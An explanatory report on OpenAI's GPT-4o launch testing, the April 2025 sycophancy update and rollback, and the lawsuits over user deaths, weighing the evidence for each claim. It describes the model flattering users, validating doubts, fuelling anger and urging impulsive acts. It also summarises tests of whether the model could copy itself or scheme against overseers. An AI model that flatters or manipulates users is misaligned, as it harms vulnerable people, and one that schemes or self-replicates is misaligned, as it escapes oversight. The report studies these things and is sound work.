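# Internal warnings before OpenAI's GPT-4o launch and its personality updates

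## What did OpenAI release, and how does it check a model before release?

GPT-4o is an AI model from OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for nearly fifteen months. OpenAI's decisions to release the original model and a later update have both drawn criticism. Before the launch, staff ran the tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with building bioweapons, in a single week, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version although some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users found that version absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

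The "o" in GPT‑4o stands for "omni". OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), describes a model that takes in any mix of text, audio, images and video and produces text, audio and images. It does this with a single neural network and answers speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly the pace of human conversation. It matched GPT‑4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, on English text and code, and outside developers paid half as much to use it. By the spring of 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small change in the default model's behavior affected a very large number of people.

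GPT-5 became the default for signed-in users on 7 August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers, some of whom said they preferred its warmth. It later set the model's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026).

### One name, several versions

OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly without changing its name. The company first trains a model on an enormous quantity of text and other data, which gives it knowledge and fluency, and then uses post-training to shape how it answers people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's 2 May post about the failed April update, explains the post-training steps. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model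 writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for different qualities. OpenAI's examples include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI also decides how much weight each signal gets. Those weights shape much of what users experience as personality, so a team can change a model's personality without meaning to.

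OpenAI can post-train the same model repeatedly, and it calls the results mainline updates. For each one, engineers try many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the combination. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and May 2025, but did not say which five. Its public release notes have six entries for the period, dated 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024 and 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. The counts probably differ because OpenAI did not consider every entry major. The September entry, for example, is mostly about uploaded files and memory.

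Those notes could be vague. In August 2024 OpenAI told users that people tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not yet describe in detail how the answers differed. In January 2025 it mentioned newer knowledge, better reading of images and more use of emoji. Staff called the two updates that matter most here GG (March 2025) and HH (April 2025), according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

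A company can change a model's manner faster by editing its system prompt than by retraining it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of a user's conversation. OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap on the Sunday after the April release, before it restored the older version.

### Sycophancy

HH's problem was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them even when that means sacrificing the truth or the people's own interests. In a harmless example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user mocking the new version asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

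A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they seem to want to hear and would have answered much the same way if their idea had been good. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, for example by kindly telling someone that few people will pay for soggy cereal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy adds that a model may learn in training to exploit the quirks of the people who judge its answers, so that the answers look better without being better.

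OpenAI wrote that, beyond complimenting users, the April version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Sycophancy was already against the principles in OpenAI's Model Spec, as Fortune pointed out during the rollback.

### The four release checks

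OpenAI described its review process in its post of 2 May 2025. The post uses the present tense, so the description fits the April 2025 update better than the launch a year earlier. OpenAI groups the checks into four kinds.

OpenAI starts with offline evaluations, which involve no members of the public. It runs the candidate model on prepared sets of questions that cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful people will find the model. OpenAI did not describe these tests as able to block a launch. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the run-up to April 2025, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, so a low score could rule a version out. The scores reflect only what was tested, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy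 at the time.

Next, OpenAI's own experts do spot checks, which staff call vibe checks. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk with the candidate at length and give their opinion on whether it seems helpful, respectful and in keeping with the company's values. OpenAI wanted these checks because people may notice things that automated tests and user trials miss. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, did the checks in April 2025. OpenAI's leaders could weigh the testers' objections against the metrics and release a model anyway, as they did with HH.

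Safety evaluations were the only kind that OpenAI said could block a launch. In these, the company gives the model dangerous requests and checks whether its answers meet a safety standard. Most of the tests cover users who want the model's help to do harm. OpenAI also tests answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health, but its wording leaves unclear whether poor results on these would have blocked a launch. It said more clearly that it used tests for hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception mostly to track progress. These checks are poorly suited to catching a flattering model, because the person at risk is an ordinary user who has asked for nothing forbidden.

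For its most advanced models, or for products that bring new risks, OpenAI adds two kinds of safety testing. One checks whether the model could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or bioweapons, under the company's written rules on catastrophic risk, the Preparedness Framework. The other is red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety document published that August, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o in four phases from early March to late June 2024. The last weeks of that work came after the launch, but OpenAI had held back some audio and video features for further safety work, and the final phase tested the voice mode, which reached most paying users only in September.

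The last check is the A/B test. Once OpenAI has run its safety checks and thinks a candidate may be an improvement, it gives the candidate to a small number of users while everyone else keeps the old version. It then compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. Four employees told the Times that the results for HH included how likely people were to come back each day. OpenAI gave no minimum score that a candidate must reach. Presumably it would not release a version that users disliked. In April 2025, favorable A/B test results were the company's main reason for releasing the update.

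OpenAI listed vibe checks second and A/B tests last, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a vibe check that came after the A/B results. OpenAI may have been listing categories, not steps in order. The order still matters to the April decision because testers who object after good A/B results are asking the company to give up the gains those results showed.

### From launch to lawsuits

The first wrongful-death suit covered here came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits over suicides and delusions followed in California courts that November, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without adequate safety, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa,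 Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Florida had filed its own suit in June.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| July 2024 | The Washington Post reports on the one-week tests | Sun Journal |
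| 27 March 2025 | OpenAI releases the update that staff call GG | OpenAI |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI completes the release of HH | OpenAI |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version | OpenAI |
| 2 May 2025 | OpenAI publishes its longer account of the failure | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | SiliconANGLE |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
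| November 2025 | Plaintiffs file seven suits in California | ConsumerAffairs |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | Taylor and colleagues |

### Admissions, reports and allegations

Outsiders know about these events from three grades of evidence, and a good deal of the public argument runs them together.

A company admission is a statement that OpenAI made in its own name and that counts against it. This is the strongest grade of evidence, since OpenAI has the records and little reason to invent a fault. One example is its acknowledgement that expert testers had doubts about the April update. But a company chooses how much to admit. In its first post on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers, whom it acknowledged only in a longer post a few days later. The software developer Simon Willison, who had found the first post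 thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a technical outage (Willison, 2025). Even in the longer post, OpenAI didn't say how many testers objected or which executives made the decision. It also presented its explanation of the cause as an early assessment, so the admission is stronger evidence that the update was sycophantic than of why it was.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" before the 2024 launch. She was responding to an accusation, so her denial should be presented alongside it and given the same scrutiny.

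The reliability of press reports varies a great deal, even within one article, depending on how many people spoke, whether they gave their names, and whether they were in a position to know. The Post's account of the rushed tests draws on three anonymous people who feared retaliation and on an unnamed representative of the team that ran the tests, who defended the work but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". Critics and a defender both describe a single week of testing, so its length is hardly in doubt, but they disagree about whether a week was enough.

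Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Some of the reporters' claims rest on far fewer sources. Three employees described an internal chat channel about sycophancy, and one member of the Model Behavior team said the team thought HH felt off. OpenAI's own post largely supports that last claim, so it depends less on a single source.

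An allegation in a complaint is the weakest grade of evidence. The plaintiff's lawyers write the complaint to open a lawsuit, before any court has tested the evidence. By itself, it shows only that someone has made the claim and is prepared to argue it before a judge. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the allegations in the October 2026 suits. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

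Complaints can still be important evidence if they quote internal documents or lead to testimony under oath. They can also repeat what is already public. Mint reports that the states cite reported cybersecurity incidents to support their case, and a claim that appears in both a newspaper and a complaint may come from a single source.

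## Was safety testing cut short before the May 2024 launch?

Most of what outsiders know about the tests before GPT-4o's launch comes from a July 2024 Washington Post article. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* repeated the story using the Post's interviews, so all three accounts rest on the same few witnesses.

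The Post's three anonymous critics said that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some safety staff felt pressure to rush a new set of tests to meet it. Before those tests began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party. One of the three objected that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and said, "We basically failed at the process." Employees complained, but the testers did the evaluations in one week.

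That quotation is harsh about the process, but it is not a claim that GPT-4o was dangerous. According to the Post, many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new testing rules as an afterthought. They had reason to expect a pass, since GPT-4o was about as good with text as GPT-4 Turbo, which the public was already using. But this was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the rules, and a company that rushes the tests on a model likely to pass may find it hard to slow down for one that might fail.

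### What the tests measured

The tests came from the Preparedness Framework and covered only catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined these as risks that could do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The testers looked at four abilities:

- cybersecurity, meaning whether the model could help with hacking
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
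- persuasion
- autonomy, meaning whether the model could act alone to copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources

OpenAI rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, and the worst of the four category ratings becomes the overall rating. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower once safety measures were in place.

OpenAI published the results in the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. To test cybersecurity skills, it gave the model ten attempts at each of 172 puzzles from hacking competitions. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school puzzles, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. In 100 trials of the autonomy tasks, it managed some of the steps needed to copy itself and keep itself running, but never completed the whole process. OpenAI rated the model low risk in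 both categories.

For the biology test, OpenAI wrote questions about making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release, with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. OpenAI then randomly assigned human experts and novices to answer them using the internet, GPT-4o, or a version trained to answer dangerous questions without refusing. It concluded that GPT-4o did not help enough to reach the medium threshold.

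Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o rated above low. OpenAI compared the effect of the model's articles and chats on people's political opinions with that of articles by professional writers. The model's material was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writing in three of twelve comparisons, just enough for a medium rating under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a new panel that reviews the scores and advises OpenAI's leaders, recommended calling the result borderline medium. GPT-4o's overall rating was therefore medium, which allowed OpenAI to release it.

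The tests did not measure flattery or what months of conversation might do to a distressed user. Running them for longer would have taught OpenAI more about weapons and hacking, but very little about the harms over which families later sued. The tests matter to those lawsuits mainly as evidence of how OpenAI behaved when safety work conflicted with a launch date.

### The preparedness team's defence

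The fullest defence of the week of testing comes from the unnamed representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests. He told the Post that a week was enough to complete them and that top executives fully supported his team. He was in a good position to know, but he also had an interest in defending his team's work.

By his account, the team anticipated the problem, and in April he told company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that time would be tight. They agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming.

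A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited time to analyse the results.

These preparations make it more believable that a week was enough, because the team had already done much of the slow work (finding evaluators, rehearsing the tests). They also suggest that testing time was short because the team had to wait for the final model and OpenAI did not delay the launch to make up for the wait.

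The fallback plan gave the tests some influence, since a bad result would have changed which version of GPT-4o the public received. It also protected the launch date, because OpenAI would have had a version to launch in May either way. That makes the early party invitations look less reckless than they do in the anonymous complaint. But the plan could work only if testers finished the tests and checked the results in time. The Post attributes the plan to the representative alone and includes no comment on it from Murati.

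The representative denied that the team had skimped on the tests, but said it was "rethinking our whole way of doing it" and that its reaction afterwards had been "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, the OpenAI spokesperson who denied cutting corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff and said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. She also pointed to the multimedia features that OpenAI had held back. The delay hurt the company because many users had expected the new voice feature at once, as The Decoder noted.

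Held cited the voluntary commitments on safety testing that OpenAI had made to the White House in 2023. Nobody outside the company could check whether the May tests honoured them. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the Post that the public has "no meaningful assurances" that AI companies follow their own policies faithfully or use sound methods.

### Testing outside the week

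The May week was only part of the testing. OpenAI writes in the system card that it ran the catastrophic-risk tests throughout the model's development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The fallback plan supports this, since it relied on a version that the team had already tested. One published study, which measured how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, must have taken more than a week, because OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and then questioned them again a week later. That study may have come after the launch, though, because the voice feature came out later than the text model.

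Tests of earlier versions can only partly substitute for tests of the final model, because further post-training may have changed its answers. OpenAI doesn't date the individual results in the card, so readers can't tell which ones came from the final week.

The external red teaming, which ran from March to June, grew larger over its four phases.

| Phase | Testers | What they tested | Conversations |
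|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates | Longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, through the voice mode of the iPhone app | Longer exchanges in real time |

At the May launch, OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts had red teamed the model, and the total eventually passed 100. Much of the red teaming therefore came before the launch, though OpenAI gives no dates for the phases.

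Unlike the Preparedness testers, the red teamers explored freely and spent much of their effort on the new risks of a model that listens and speaks. They tried to make it imitate people's voices, identify strangers, produce erotic or violent speech and repeat conspiracy theories. Their work is good evidence that OpenAI took the voice feature seriously, but weaker evidence on whether the company had finished measuring the risks of weapons, hacking and autonomy by 13 May.

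Red teaming also produced a warning that looks more important now than it did then, because some early testers talked as if they had formed a bond with the model. OpenAI's card quotes one remark, "This is our last day together." The company thought these cases seemed benign but called for research into how such attachments might develop over longer periods. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some red teamers told the voice mode "I'll miss you" when testing ended, and that the voice mode prompted OpenAI's first study of ChatGPT's effect on users' emotional well-being, which its researchers carried out with a team at M.I.T. That autumn the researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users. So by August 2024 OpenAI had noticed emotional attachment in its own testing and treated it as a subject for research, but it had no test for attachment that could have delayed a release.

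Two independent groups also examined the model, but only after OpenAI had launched the text version, so their results could not have influenced the decision to launch. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, gave it 77 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested whether the model could scheme, meaning pursue its own aims while deceiving the people in charge of it, and thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could do so catastrophically. These results give no reason to think that OpenAI's low rating for autonomy was wrong. OpenAI may not have broken its rules by waiting until after the launch, because the framework called for outside auditors only if the risks were high enough, according to the Post.

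### Nine days and a refused delay

That October, Fortune published a harsher account, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). It quotes one anonymous source who called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards". Another said that teams had only nine days for the safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. The nine days and the one week may refer to the same work. Neither news organisation gives start and end dates, and one source may have counted preparation or analysis that the other left out.

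The person who gave the nine-day figure also said that the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at safety teams' request, over the objections of commercial staff, but this time she told them that the date could not change. Her spokesperson disputed that pressures like these had led her to leave OpenAI that September. The article includes no response from her about the refusal. Her reported answer is consistent with the fallback plan, which was to change the model and keep the launch date if the results were bad.

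Some plaintiffs have since alleged that Altman overruled safety staff, but Kahn and colleagues attribute the refusal over GPT-4o to Murati. They describe Altman overriding staff objections to release o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched in September 2024.

Their sources said OpenAI chose the date largely because of Google. OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, and it scheduled its own live demonstration for the day before. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes decide when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with the preparedness representative's account. If the tests had helped to set the date, he would have had little reason to start planning in April for a shortage of time in May. The timing fits the sources' explanation, but it does not prove what OpenAI's leaders were thinking.

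Kahn and colleagues go well beyond the Post in reporting that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing when it launched the model, and that the safety team had made only a preliminary judgement that GPT-4o was safe. The preparedness representative had said that a week was enough to complete the tests. Both accounts could be largely true if the team ran every test but had not finished checking the results, and his warning to the Safety Advisory Group about limited time is some evidence for this. If tests were still running on 13 May, he was wrong on the most important point, that a week was enough to complete them.

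The sources stayed anonymous because they feared breaking confidentiality clauses in their contracts. The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of the timeline, and Kahn and colleagues say multiple sources independently confirmed those parts to Fortune. Some of these people may also have spoken to the Post or the Journal, so adding up each outlet's sources could count the same person twice. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of the Fortune article's characterisations.

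### The disputed persuasion result

The most serious claim about GPT-4o's ratings comes from one of Kahn and colleagues' sources. According to this source, a safety researcher found after the launch that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, and told others inside the company that it might deserve a "high" rating. If the researcher was right, OpenAI was selling a model that it should have held back under its own rules, which did not allow the release of a model that still rated high after safety measures.

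OpenAI told Fortune it had determined that the model was safe to release with a medium rating. The company said the higher ratings, which came after the release, resulted from a flaw in their testing method and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely.

In its reply, OpenAI accepts that some tests produced higher ratings, but this doesn't establish whether those ratings were right. Kahn and colleagues don't report the scores, the design of the tests, or what the flaw was. OpenAI mentions no result above medium in the persuasion section of the system card, and it isn't clear whether the researcher raised the concern before or after the company published the card. The public evidence is not enough to confirm that GPT-4o exceeded the limit.

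OpenAI's point about hundreds of millions of users is weak support for its rating, because a persuasive model might shift votes or spread false beliefs without causing an obvious accident. But a flaw in the method is quite plausible. The published persuasion study compared small shifts in survey answers, and the medium rating depended on three comparisons out of twelve, so small changes in the method could perhaps have moved the rating in either direction.

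OpenAI later dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework. In Fortune's (2025) coverage of the change in April 2025, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the company could reasonably address malicious persuasion through its terms of use, and said the risk is hard to evaluate before release. That difficulty makes OpenAI's explanation of the high ratings more plausible, but it also makes the official medium rating less certain.

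### Leike and Saunders

Accounts of the GPT-4o launch often mention two former employees who criticised OpenAI under their own names, but neither was describing the week of tests.

Jan Leike co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to prevent existential risks from AI systems far more advanced than GPT-4o. He resigned days after the launch and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." His post criticized the company's priorities in general rather than GPT-4o specifically, and a different team ran the model's safety tests. Leike was senior enough to know how OpenAI divided its attention between research and products. He later joined Anthropic, a competitor.

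His co-leader Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left at the same time, and the company announced his resignation the day after the launch. He had been absent since Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, so his departure is poor evidence about the tests.

William Saunders, a research engineer, resigned in February 2024, about three months before the launch. On a podcast he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He said he "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI", according to The Decoder. Because he had already left, he could not have seen the May tests from inside the company. If he was right, the hurry that spring was part of an existing pattern at OpenAI. Murati reportedly granted delays in the past, which suggests the pattern had exceptions.

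The critics may also have spoken for one side of a divided company. Fortune (2024) noted in May that OpenAI had hired hundreds of people since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, often from product, sales and marketing jobs, while its earlier staff came from AI research or safety. Some employees who stayed told Kahn and colleagues that the departing safety staff were too academic, or so worried about AI that they were reluctant to ever release a product. Employees on the two sides could have described the same week of tests very differently.

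Confidentiality agreements help explain why so few people spoke openly. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from such agreements so they could warn regulators and the public about safety risks.

### Admitted, disputed and unknown

OpenAI itself has admitted that the launch was hard on its teams and that GPT-4o received higher persuasion ratings in some later tests. It has also disclosed that METR and Apollo Research did their work after the text launch. The report of a single week of testing is a slightly weaker admission because it comes from an unnamed member of the team, though Held did not dispute the figure in the comments the Post printed.

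OpenAI clearly compressed the safety tests. The main dispute is whether it completed them. The evidence that it launched before finishing or checking them comes from anonymous sources, and the preparedness representative contradicts it. OpenAI also denies that Google's conference determined the launch date and says the higher persuasion ratings were unsound.

Three facts that would settle much of this are not public. The first is how far the launched model differed from the version the team had already tested, since a small difference would make a short final round of tests much easier to defend. The second is what test result would have triggered the fallback plan. The third is when the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation. OpenAI writes in the card that the group reviewed the results and recommended the ratings, but gives no date, so the public does not know how much of the evidence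 the group had seen when GPT-4o launched.

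## What do the lawsuits allege, and what evidence do they offer?

People who sue a company can demand its documents and question its staff under oath, so the suits over GPT-4o may make those three facts public. For now, the plaintiffs seem to know little more about the launch than newspapers have reported. They have stronger evidence of what ChatGPT told particular users, because they have the conversations.

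### Who has sued

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unidentified employees and investors. Their son Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He was 16 when he died on 11 April 2025. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

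The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025, four on behalf of the families of people who had died and three on behalf of users who had survived.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue. Attorney General James Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) relies on consumer and public nuisance law, so the state probably does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any one death. The complaint lists ten practices as unfair, including selling a dangerous product without adequate safety testing.

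Ten days later Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died in July 2025.

According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states that sued on 14 October 2026 share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next without enough testing, collecting children's data without proper consent, and releasing agents (AI systems that act on their own) that have committed computer crimes. The GPT-4o launch is therefore a smaller part of these suits than of the Raines' suit.

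### The common story

The Raines' lawyers give the fullest account of the launch. They allege that Altman learned in the spring of 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, and that he moved the launch of GPT-4o from later in the year to 13 May, the day before Google's event. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming.

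Florida's lawyers tell the same story in much the same words. They had evidently read the Raine complaint, which they cite several times for Adam's conversations. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains a shorter version, and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has nearly the same sentence about Altman.

Other plaintiffs worded the charge more loosely. Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) and *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025), two of the seven November suits, both allege that Altman "knowingly accelerated" the launch and bypassed safety protocols. A suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, quoted by Fortune (2025) in December, alleges that OpenAI cut the testing to a week "over its safety team's objections". That allegation doesn't name who overruled the team, and it fits the press reports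 better than the claim about Altman does.

Many of the complaints share lawyers or material, so the same story appearing in a dozen of them doesn't amount to a dozen separate pieces of evidence. Tech Justice Law's lawyers worked on the Raine, Carrier and Lines complaints and the seven from November, and Florida's lawyers borrowed from the Raines'. Michele Lantieri, who survived a psychotic episode after five weeks of using GPT-4o, has a different firm, Stranch, Jennings & Garvey (2026), which repeated the claim about one week of testing when it sued in March 2026. Her lead lawyer, Lesley Weaver, said the firm's investigation had shown that OpenAI's safety teams warned of the risks, but the firm named no document or witness in its announcement.

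### Where each claim comes from

The Raines make their claims about OpenAI "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things plaintiffs believe are true but did not see for themselves. Florida's lawyers use it for everything except OpenAI's public statements. Plaintiffs are allowed to do this, but readers have to look elsewhere for supporting evidence.

| Allegation | What the Raines and Florida cite for it | What the press had reported |
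|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moved the launch to 13 May to precede Google | Nothing | Anonymous sources told Kahn and colleagues that Google was a large part of the reason for the date, and OpenAI denied it |
| Months of testing became one week | The Raines cite unnamed "reports" | The Post reported that testers did the catastrophic-risk tests in one week |
| OpenAI planned a launch party before it knew the model was safe | Florida cites a Futurism article | An anonymous critic told the Post |
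| The preparedness team felt "squeezed" | Nothing | A member of the team told the Post, and added that a week was enough |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Nothing | Anonymous sources told Kahn and colleagues that Murati refused a delay |

The Google allegation has decent support in press reports, but not in the complaints. Kahn and colleagues' sources described why OpenAI chose its launch date. Their accounts don't support the Raines' additional claims that Altman made the decision himself and that OpenAI had meant to release the model later in the year.

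The claim about months of testing mixes two kinds of work. The week of testing that the Post reported covered only catastrophic risks, whereas the Raines' lawyers write that staff wanted more time for red teaming, which outsiders had been doing since early March. "Months" may come from a comparison with GPT-4, which OpenAI evaluated for months before its release, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

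The lawyers' use of "squeezed" is the clearest case of selective quotation. Both complaints present it as an admission by the preparedness team that the testing was inadequate, but the man who conceded it was defending his team and called the week of testing sufficient. A judge or jury who heard the whole interview might well think it helps OpenAI as much as the families. The lawyers also quote the Post on employees' dismay that OpenAI had treated its new testing rules as an afterthought, but leave out that many of those employees had expected the model to pass.

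The lawyers also say that OpenAI's rules required outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk, so the lack of auditors would break those rules only if the lawyers proved that rating wrong.

The complaints' weakest evidence concerns the people who resigned. The Raines' lawyers write that the rushed launch "triggered" an exodus of safety researchers, and Florida's lawyers write in a footnote that it was why Sutskever and Leike left. Neither complaint cites a statement by either man connecting his resignation to GPT-4o. Both also quote Saunders on rushed safety work without mentioning that he had left three months before the launch.

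Carrier's lawyers get the order of events wrong. They write that Leike warned that safety had taken a back seat, and that Altman agreed and promised to do more but "instead" overruled his safety team and rushed GPT-4o out. Leike posted his warning on 17 May 2024, four days after the launch, so Altman had not yet made the promise when GPT-4o came out. The Lines complaint has the same mistake, which suggests that the lawyers reused the passage without checking its dates.

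### Did Altman overrule the safety staff?

The Raines allege that Altman took part in bringing GPT-4o to market while knowing that the testing was insufficient. This allegation matters more than the others because it would make one named person responsible, and it is part of the plaintiffs' case for holding him personally liable.

None of the complaints offers a document or a witness for this claim. The Raines' lawyers state it in one sentence and follow it with the anonymous remark about the launch party, which doesn't mention Altman. Florida's lawyers do the same. Their only footnote there, to Futurism in July 2024, comes after the party remark and presumably supports only that. Carrier's lawyers make the claim twice without a source.

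The Raines' own complaint also gives a reason to doubt that they have a witness to the conversation in which Altman allegedly overruled people. The defendants include ten unnamed employees who, the lawyers say, authorised the compressed testing and overrode recommendations to delay the launch. The lawyers promise to add the names when they learn them. Altman could have acted with others, but plaintiffs with such a witness would probably know who else took part.

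Press reports suggest that Murati refused the delay. She may have been passing on Altman's decision, which would make both accounts true, and the plaintiffs may have witnesses they have not yet disclosed. So far, there is some evidence that someone senior refused a delay but no public evidence that it was Altman.

Florida's lawyers do cite sources for other accusations about Altman, mostly an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They write that in December 2022 he assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that the board later learned the panel had not approved some of them. They also write that in 2023 he told OpenAI's president that a new model did not need a safety review, citing legal advice that the company's general counsel did not recognise. Altman has denied being dishonest, and Florida's lawyers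 quote him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". If accurate, these reports make it easier to believe that he would disregard a safety team, but they concern other releases.

OpenAI did not directly address the allegation in the days after the Raines sued, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*. Companies often say little about a new lawsuit, so this is weak evidence of whether the allegation is true.

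### Would a longer review have prevented the harm?

Even if the plaintiffs prove everything they allege about the launch, they would still have to connect it to the deaths. The compressed tests covered only catastrophic risks, so running them for longer would not have helped Adam Raine. The plaintiffs need to show that OpenAI would have used extra time for different tests, and that those tests would have found the problem.

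Their best evidence comes from OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-5, published in August 2025, which includes test scores for GPT-4o. On an older kind of test, which uses single harmful requests, GPT-4o had a perfect score for requests for self-harm instructions. Its score in the same category fell to 73.5% on a newer kind, which uses conversations of several turns and is closer to how people use a chatbot. The Raines' lawyers conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated questions and had missed a weakness that appears as people keep talking.

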